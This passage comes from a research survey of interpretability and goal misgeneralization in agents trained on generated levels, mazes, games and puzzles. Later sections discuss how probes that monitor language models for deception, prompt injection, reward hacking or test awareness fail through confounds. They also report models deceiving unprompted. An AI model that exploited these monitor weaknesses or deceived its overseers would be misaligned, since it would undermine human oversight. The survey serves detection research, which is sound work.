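There were clues. Hilton's team made a composite picture of what the coin feature responded to at each position on the screen, and its left half was nearly blank, because coins never appear there. The same feature also responded to the speed square when the agent was moving right at full speed. The team even named the artifact. Some objects had attributions of the wrong sign, and the team suggested that correlations in the level generator might be responsible, such as coins and long walls both appearing at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage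 points when the end comes into view. The network could credit the coin with a and the wall with b in any proportions that satisfy

$$a + b = 2$$

including 1 and 1, or −1 for the coin and 3 for the wall. All of these give the same estimate on every training level.

In principle, attribution could do better than reward here, because each network has specific values of a and b, and a clean decomposition would reveal them. Such a decomposition needs one feature that responds to coins wherever they are and another that responds to walls. Examples from ordinary levels can't show whether the features are separate in this way.

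### Moving the coin

The well-trained agent that Hilton's team had analysed was available to download. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran it and their own agents on levels with the coin in random places. Like their agents, it ignored the coin and only ran into it by accident.

This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The CoinRun agent still jumps over pits and dodges enemies when the coin has moved. Getting stuck or falling into the lava would have been a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than capability failure, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach very bad states.

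They make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. One explanation averages over possible goals and asks how likely τ would be if the agent were pursuing each of them. The other averages over simple rules that map what the agent sees to an action, with no goal in mind. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new setting is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

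In a small grid world, paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position received a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route. The definition works in a grid where one can list every possible goal, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable elsewhere.

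The substitute goal does not have to match the intended one perfectly during training. In another of their games, an agent collects keys and earns reward for opening chests, using up one key per chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game draws in a corner of the screen.

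Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how rare the revealing levels must be for this to happen. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible return, it can stop at this agent whenever

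$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

The result shows that the wrong goal is possible, and says nothing about how likely a network is to learn it. It does extend the equal-return argument to generators that occasionally break their own pattern. (Their proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return.)

### The critic and the actor learned different things

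The agents in these experiments have an actor, which outputs the policy, and a critic, which outputs the value estimate. The two share most of a network, but the agent doesn't use the critic to choose actions. Hilton's team had built their features from attributions to the critic, so Langosco and colleagues tested both the actor and the critic.

The researchers compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also computed gradient maps for the critic, which highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. But the sign of the attribution was often hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to count in the agent's favour. They concluded from the maps only that the wall seemed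 to matter more and that the coin might still matter somewhat. The image comparison gave a clearer answer and needed only the critic's value output.

To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall passable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, even though the critic's estimate in a typical run peaked just before the wall, where the coin would normally be.

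So the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "being at the end wall is good". Even a perfectly accurate interpretation of the critic would have led to the wrong prediction for the passable wall. An investigator who wants to know what an agent will do has to attribute the policy's output as well. The coin's positive value in the original analysis was evidence about the critic's output rather than the policy's.

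#### Repeating the feature analysis on altered levels

jbkjr and Langosco also applied the tools of Hilton's team to frames from levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. The features changed too. On ordinary levels one feature had clearly picked out coins, whereas on the altered levels several features had coins among their strongest examples, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called these results "somewhat inconclusive". The network seemed sensitive to coins in some way that depended on their surroundings.

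Hilton replied in a comment on their post. Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out several problems with the new analysis:

- The game exists in two versions, and only the original paints the speed squares. The agent had trained on the original, while the altered levels came from the other version, so the frames were unfamiliar in more ways than the coin's position.
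- The reanalysis used altered levels both to choose the features and to compute their attributions. The old coin feature might still have had some influence, too weak for the factorisation to select it. Choosing features on ordinary levels and computing attributions on altered ones would settle this.
- A drop in the coin feature's attribution could mean that the feature responds less to a moved coin, or that the later layers give the response less weight.
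- Galleries show only the strongest examples, so a feature may respond mostly to something else and still have a gallery full of coins. Hilton had seen this in the original analysis, where a feature with buzzsaws in every example often responded to plain platforms.

The missing speed squares could matter a good deal, because the coin feature had responded to one of them. These objections apply to the explanation and not to the behavioural result, since the agent ignored the coin in any case. Changing one thing in the environment therefore doesn't guarantee a clean comparison inside the network.

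Sparse autoencoders may not separate coins from buzzsaws any better than matrix factorisation does. The one direct comparison from a similar agent is in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which tested autoencoders against single channels in an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. It reports that every interpretable feature the autoencoders found was already present in a single channel. For features that predict the agent's next move, the autoencoders scored 5.9% lower on average than single channels on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The layers had only 32 channels, and autoencoders may have more to offer in larger networks.

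### Agents trained with cheese in the corner

Researchers have done more interpretability work on the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues than on the CoinRun agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the one trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five region. They chose it partly because they already knew it misgeneralized.

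The researchers first tested the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a junction between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had learned much of the intended goal as well as the shortcut of heading for the corner. A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the model accounted for the number of steps, which is odd for an agent that sees the whole maze and can't walk through walls.

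The researchers looked at a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network and found by eye that 11 of the channels tracked the cheese. To check, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels mostly carried the cheese's position but also something else. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any of these edits, which means that the network had other cheese-tracking parts that the researchers had not found.

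This is a convincing account of how the agent pursues the intended goal. The shortcut was harder to isolate. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that the highest reachable point at the top right was further up, and recorded the difference in activations. Adding this difference to the network's activations made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. They also had to know in advance that the corner was the thing to vary.

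#### A channel that means "go up"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the shortcut more directly. Its author compared activations in two mazes that differ by one wall. The path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer stood out among the activations that changed. When the cheese was in its training region, a total activation above 30 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the channel was that active, and usually missed the cheese. A channel for "right" behaved the same way.

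In the training mazes, "the cheese is up" and "the corner is up" are nearly always true together, so either label would have fit channel 121. Only mazes with the cheese away from the corner showed that the channel often pointed to the corner.

The author then set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This shows that the channel influences the agent's moves. The result is weaker evidence of a repair, because going up is rarely the right move in these mazes, and suppressing an "up" signal would help almost any agent that went up too often.

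The same post lists regularities in the mazes that a casual viewer could easily miss. With rows and columns numbered from zero, every square with two even coordinates is a corridor and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall. The author noticed this after a week of looking at mazes, not by examining the network. It is unknown whether the agent relies on this pattern.

#### A missing feature that was there

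Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show how easily a search can go wrong in the other direction. They examined the first-layer channels one at a time and found responses to walls, paths and corners, but none specific to the cheese. A few layers later, some channels responded near the mouse, but still none responded to the cheese. One explanation they considered was that the agent had learned to ignore the cheese because it was always in roughly the same place.

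That would fit the known bias, but their later analysis is evidence against it. When they grouped pixels by value across all channels at once, the cheese pixels formed a recognisable group in the first layer, so the information was present even though single-channel pictures had not shown it. Mini and colleagues had also found 11 cheese-tracking channels deeper in the network.

Trim and Grayston also removed the cheese and found that the agent chose "up" with a probability above 80%. This could mean that the agent preferred the corner or just preferred going up, so they built a maze in which the way to the corner began with a step to the left. The agent went left with 96% probability. These behavioural tests, each on a single maze, did more to identify the shortcut than the accompanying saliency maps.

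In all three studies, the researchers knew about the corner bias before they examined the network, so their work explains parts of a known bias but doesn't show that feature analysis would have found it. Such biases are easier to find when the policy is readable. In one case study, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree as the policy for an agent in a small grid world, where the goal was always in the top right corner and a patch of lava never moved. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. This environment was also a test for this kind of failure, so the reader of the tree knew what to look for.

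### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues built another maze to test which visual cue an agent would follow. They trained the agent to reach a yellow line placed at random, so that it couldn't rely on position. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 mazes, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced this preference to the way computers store colour. They first noticed that shrinking the picture for the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, a rendering artifact that gave the gem an unfair advantage. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze, and cut the GPU time needed to train an agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. That let them train more than 1,000 agents and test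 them over more than 10 million episodes.

In one experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem.

A yellow pixel has high values for red and green and none for blue, so an agent can find a yellow goal through either the red or the green channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can see a yellow gem but not a red line. Some agents' apparent preference for yellow may therefore arise because they can't see the red line. If so, an agent's choice between a green line and a red line should predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The first choice did predict the second, accounting for 56% of the variation between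 agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship, and a few agents behaved in ways that the colour channels don't explain.

This account comes entirely from behavioural tests, although it is a claim about what happens inside the network. It would be easy to check with the tools in this section, for instance by blanking one colour channel at a time and attributing the policy's output to the remaining channels.

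A feature analysis of one network may not apply to others, because retraining with a new seed may produce an agent that earns the same reward through a different shortcut. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Hilton's team and Mini's team each drew their detailed conclusions from a single trained network.

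Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to guide the agents' choices more than colour did. The objects and mazes differ from the earlier ones, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that such agents don't always go by colour.

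Most of these agents had trained on one goal and then on another, and Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage survived the second. This bears on a guess in the post about channel 121 that the maze agent learned to head for the corner early in training and only later learned to seek the cheese, without fully losing the earlier habit. If so, an artifact that affects only early training could leave the agent with a shortcut that persists after developers remove the artifact, and examining the final environment would not reveal the cause.

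### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton's team found readable features only in the layer that detects objects, and only after training on many game levels. To explain this, they proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network tends to develop readable features at a given level of detail, such as whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, so the network needs general object detectors. But the generator draws those objects from a small set of fixed pictures, so the network can handle finer details by memorising a few patterns of pixels.

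To test this, the team trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then independently judged whether each agent's features were interpretable. Each value in the table is an average over the two agents, and values in the last column are also averaged over the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
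|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is strong, but the judgments behind it are rough. For agents with 100 training levels, the share of interpretable features ranged from 3.75% to 52.5% depending on the agent and the judge. The judges did not know how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smoothly its value estimate rose. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. Hilton's team called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

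Another way to study a feature is to start from random noise and adjust the picture until the feature responds strongly. For the CoinRun agent, this produced only shapeless clouds of colour. The team then retrained the agent with procedurally generated artwork to add visual variety, but the pictures were no better. This result fits poorly with their idea that a lack of variety makes features hard to interpret. They suggested that the game may be solvable with simple visual tricks however varied it looks.

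For someone looking for artifacts, the hypothesis would be most useful as a warning that the generator fails to vary something when features make no sense. It worked that way for the agents with 100 levels. The coin shows why this warning can't be relied on, because its position relative to the end of the level never varied and its feature still looked sensible. The scoring made this more likely. Judges asked whether a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense, and a coin feature that raises the estimate passes both tests.

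Too little variety in training levels may even make features look cleaner. The post on channel 121 of the maze agent raises the question of whether a tidy "go up" channel would exist if the mazes were less regular. Nobody has reported training the same network on more random mazes to find out.

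## Probing models trained on synthetic games, mazes and logic puzzles

Researchers use probes to look for a property they chose in advance, whereas in feature analysis they have to name whatever they find. Probes have given good evidence that some networks track the state of a simulated world. They have done less to expose artifacts, which researchers have mostly found by testing a model on data from a second generator or by counting things in the training data.

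### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer (the network design behind most language models) on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, was given only the squares played so far, without the board or the rules, and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

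Li and colleagues labelled the activations by replaying each game with a program that outputs whether each square is black, white or empty. They trained probes on 80% of the activations and measured errors on the rest. A linear probe got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, and a probe with one hidden layer reduced this to 1.7%.

That figure needs a baseline, because even an untrained network passes some information about the moves from layer to layer. On a copy of the model with random weights, the same kind of probe got at least 25% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) added a baseline that ignores the moves and guesses the most common content of each square at each point in the game. This baseline is right 61.8% of the time, so a probe could reach that accuracy just by learning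 how random games usually unfold.

Similar positions can also leak between the training and held-out sets. Li and colleagues split individual positions at random, so two positions from the same game, with most of their discs in common, could end up in different sets. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 separate games and still found accuracy above 99%, so this leakage does not explain the result.

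#### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn to produce the right answers without the network having encoded them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed training the same probe on random labels and comparing the two accuracies, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

If the difference is small, the probe's score may reflect its own capacity rather than anything in the network.

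Researchers can also design control labels to rule out a particular artifact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels have a higher AUROC than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The equivalent for Othello would be to shuffle the board labels among game positions with the same move number.

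#### Editing the board

None of these checks shows that the model uses the board. To test that, Li and colleagues changed the activations x until the probe reported a slightly different board B′, with one disc's colour flipped:

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here p(x) is the probe's output, 𝓛 measures its disagreement with the new board B′, and α is the step size. The researchers ran the rest of the network on the edited activations and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on B′. Counting both missing and illegal moves, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it.

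When the test was repeated on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more convincing than the one on reachable boards, where a model might rely on patterns in random play that usually occur with a given board.

#### Choosing the labels

The linear probe had failed because of its labels. Nanda and colleagues relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probe's best accuracy then rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

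A little algebra shows why. Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

$$c = s \cdot t$$

A linear probe can read s but can't multiply it by t, so it does badly on colour, c, even though the network holds the information needed to compute it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks information about a property. If the probe's data had contained only positions with Black to move, c would always have equalled s, and the two would have been as ambiguous as the coin and the end of the level.

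#### Many local rules

Decoding the board from a model's activations does not reveal how the model computes its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, Othello-GPT often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be decoded. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in late games, reducing average errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the model seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

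*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits small decision trees to individual neurons to find the rules they implement. Some neurons in layers 4 to 6 detect particular disc patterns that make one move legal, and interventions confirmed that they contribute to predicting that move. A collection of such local rules could predict legal moves almost perfectly in random games and still fail on patterns that random play seldom produces, and a board probe would not show which patterns those are.

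Li and colleagues did find one way to see the data source's influence inside the model. They edited each square in the model's internal representation of the board and mapped how much each edit changed the probability of the chosen move. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In a model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect when players are trying to win. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could guess from the first model's maps what it had been trained to do.

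Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reviews studies of transformers trained on mazes, in which probes and sparse autoencoders recovered the connections between cells. In chess, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the engine Leela Chess Zero represents future best moves and depends on them in some positions. These studies are evidence that networks can learn the intended structure, but researchers found the cases in which networks learned something else in other ways.

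### Logic puzzles and graph search

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li et al., 2022) trained BERT, an older language model, on logic puzzles from two generators. Each puzzle lists some facts about Alice and some if-then rules, and BERT must decide whether another statement about her follows. The first generator picks facts and rules at random and works out the answers. The second assigns the answers first and then picks facts and rules that agree with them. Either generator can produce any puzzle in the set.

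On puzzles that need six steps of reasoning, the model trained on the first generator scored 95.5% on new puzzles from that generator but 57.3% on puzzles from the second. Training on both didn't solve the problem, because accuracy fell to 55.2% on puzzles from a slightly modified version of the second generator. The network was large enough for the task, since Zhang and colleagues were able to set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle correctly.

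They found one reason by counting rules. Adding a rule to a puzzle can only make more statements provable, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "true". This was the answer for 92.7% of the first generator's puzzles with 80 rules. To test whether BERT relied on this, they built a version of the data in which the number of rules did not predict the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. The original model's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced puzzles. A model trained on balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on the second generator's puzzles, up from 57.3%, but most of the gap remained.

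The rule count is only partly an artifact. The correlation follows from logic and will appear in almost any generator, but its strength depends on how the generator samples. Removing several such cues at once also means generating many puzzles that are then discarded. For one combination of values, Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing the number of facts required generating 5.5 times as many puzzles as they kept. Adding the average rule length raised this to 20 times, and adding the number of rules raised it to 55.6 times. *RobustLR* (2022) uses a less demanding method and keeps the numbers of true and false statements similar within each puzzle's set of facts and rules.

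Researchers found this fault without examining the network's internals. Erasing information about the number of rules from BERT's activations and measuring the drop in performance could have shown that BERT relied on it, but an investigator would first have had to think of testing the number of rules.

#### A generator that made the task too easy

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports a similar problem with graphs. The model receives a set of one-way links between points and has to choose the next step on a path from a start to a goal. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search to tell the right path from the wrong ones. A simple random generator mostly produced graphs with a lookahead of one or two. With 41 points, lookaheads above six were possible but extremely unlikely. After training on 883 million examples, the model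 had low accuracy even at a lookahead of five, which did occur in its training data.

The researchers then wrote a generator that made all lookaheads equally common. In their basic design, the start had no incoming link and every other point had exactly one. A model could have exploited this new artifact, so the researchers added a path leading into the start and extra points with varied connections. The model trained on this version was nearly perfect on test graphs from all the generators.

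Circuit analysis showed what this second model had learned. The researchers changed the network's attention weights, which control how much one position copies from another, and kept those that affected the answer. They then used patching to find out what information each one relied on. The activation for each point held a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merged such sets. If a set covers paths of up to r steps, merging it with another of the same reach can cover 2r steps, so the reach can grow as

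$$r_{\ell} \le 2^{\ell}$$

after ℓ layers. The method identified this algorithm in the trained model on almost all examples and did not find it in an untrained one.

The analysis also helped explain a remaining failure, in which a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. It showed that models often merged smaller sets than they could have, since training never required more. Tests on a different generator, though, revealed the original fault.

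Adding harder training examples does not always help. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained one-layer models to decide whether points in a graph are connected. The models learned the proper algorithm when no two connected points in the training graphs were more than three links apart. When the training graphs also included connected points four links apart, which is more than one layer can handle, the models relied on a heuristic.

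### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The most detailed recent study of this kind revisits a model that had seemed to fail. The model comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), for which a team led by Keyon Vafa trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The best model chose legal turns 99% of the time, but when the team rebuilt a street map from its routes, some streets ran in physically impossible directions. Random errors alone could not explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a much better map. The team concluded that the model was far from recovering the true street map.

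Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map of the streets in the activations of the model trained on random walks. To get a direction for each intersection, they averaged the activations from moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. With these averages they identified the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Separate probes recovered the intersection a legal move leads to in 89.2% of cases, so the model had also encoded how the streets connect.

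To check that the model used this information, Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi from intersection X to intersection T inside the network:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

Both intersections were one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. The model then chose the right move for T in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used random intersections, and in none without an edit. Directions from an ordinary linear probe worked in at most 59% of cases, although the probe read the position with up to 98.1% accuracy. A direction that is good for reading a property may not be the one the network uses most.

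#### Why a model with a good map takes illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the errors to situations that the training rides had hardly covered. Those rides began nine moves from the destination, while the test rides began a median of 32 moves away. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of ordinary states and 5.4% of test states. In such states, the internal signal for the taxi's position weakened. Because the model represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activation space, noise can then activate the representation of the wrong intersection, and the model outputs a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position.

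When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal throughout the ride, the share of test rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder test that kept forcing the taxi onto detours, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which still left many failures. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding the missing situations to the training data but did not report trying it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had kept its test journeys within the range of its training rides so that failures at long-range planning would not look like errors in the map.

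The behavioural tests were the first to show that the model is unreliable, but the explanation drawn from them was wrong. An engineer who accepted that explanation might have changed the network to help it learn a map, when the more likely fault was in how the generator chose rides.

The model also reproduced a pattern from its data generator. Its training rides were random walks, so its own routes wandered towards the destination and often overshot it. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in one layer that could shift the model between wandering and taking nearly the shortest route. Random walks were nevertheless far better than more direct routes as training data for learning the map. In a network of the same size trained on noisy versions of the shortest routes, only 17.1% of intersections reached 90% accuracy.

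### Orbits and tests by retraining

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained on simulated planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then briefly retrained it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit those predictions returned nonsensical laws that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

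They call their general method an "inductive bias probe", but it doesn't read activations. It retrains the model on many small artificial datasets D and examines its predictions m̂<sub>D</sub>. Let φ(x) be the true state after input x, such as the Othello board after a list of moves. For yes-or-no predictions, the method measures two things:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

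$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big]$$

The first is high if the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and the second is high if it separates inputs with different states. In Othello, models tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead of by the position of every disc. The earlier probes showed that a model encodes the board and uses it to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues measured what it carries over to a new task, so the findings don't contradict each other.

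The taxi model has a similar tendency, since intersections with the same legal turns have similar activations. Beckmann and colleagues think this makes the model more robust, because confusing two such intersections usually leads to a legal turn anyway.

The orbit experiment found a fault by examining how the model behaved after retraining. It did not identify an artifact in the simulator, which used Newton's law. A model may not need to represent force to predict the next position in an orbit.

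### When the probe learns an artifact

A probe also learns from training data and can pick up shortcuts from it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely co-occur with it. The risk is high for probes that monitor language models, because researchers usually train these probes on synthetic conversations, which are off-policy if the monitored model did not write them.

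In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model, using conversations written by four other language models. One probe was meant to detect whether a reply followed the user's instruction. When the four models received only a general description of this concept, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.71 on six test sets, even with 590 training conversations. The same kind of probe reached 0.98 when trained on examples from the test sets.

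The drop of 0.27 arose mainly because a reply can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, such as refusing without reason or embellishing a source, and learning one way helped little with the others. On real examples, probes trained on one kind of failure had a median AUROC of only 0.59 on the rest, while the figure for detecting high-stakes situations was 0.87. The choice among the four writers made little overall difference to the level the probes approached, so using another model's text does not by itself explain the drop.

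Formatting can cause similar problems. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) trained probes to detect hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Probes trained on a single formatted template flagged 30–55% of plain-text attacks in applications absent from their training data, while probes trained on six templates flagged 51–81%.

Lie detectors have more subtle confounds. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement worked on the others. The probes did poorly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected a false statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested three things a probe might detect instead of truth: how likely the text is, whether it agrees with the character the model is playing, and whether the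 model is following instructions. For each, the researchers built a dataset that reverses the usual correlation with truth, much as others moved the coin in CoinRun.

Training a lie detector on off-policy text can make it unreliable in ways that are hard to predict. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests probes on models that deceived without being told to. The probes had been trained on off-policy text in which models were instructed to deceive. They separated honest from deceptive answers in one model but failed in another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged. The same risk applies to probes that detect reward hacking or whether a model recognizes that it is being tested.

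Mixing in the model's own text creates another possible shortcut. If authorship varies with honesty, a probe could learn to detect who wrote an answer instead of whether it is honest. *Telling FIBS* (2026) therefore adds off-policy examples to the groups of data where this could happen.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) used a similar control for models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. A probe that separates these facts from ordinary true ones might be detecting traces of synthetic text instead of falsehood, so the researchers also implanted true facts and included them in the probe's training data. They point out that a very capable model might notice that a fact seems to come from synthetic data and become suspicious of it. A probe that detects such traces would be a useful lead for someone looking for artifacts.

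## Tracing a language model's odd behaviour to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The researchers did not know what triggered the switch, so they had no property to probe for. Instead, they used a tool that turns activations into English text, and reading its output led them to a fault in the training data. In the maze studies, by contrast, researchers already knew about the bias before they examined the network.

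### How a natural language autoencoder works

The tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h from one layer and writes a description z. The activation enters the verbaliser's prompt at a point where the numbers for a word would normally go. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a guess at the original activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the two:

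$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the smaller the error. To report how well the round trip works, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

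$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. The team therefore first trains both halves on summaries in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text snippet. This warm start gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and a penalty during later training keeps the verbaliser close to its initial style. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became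 only slightly worse, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

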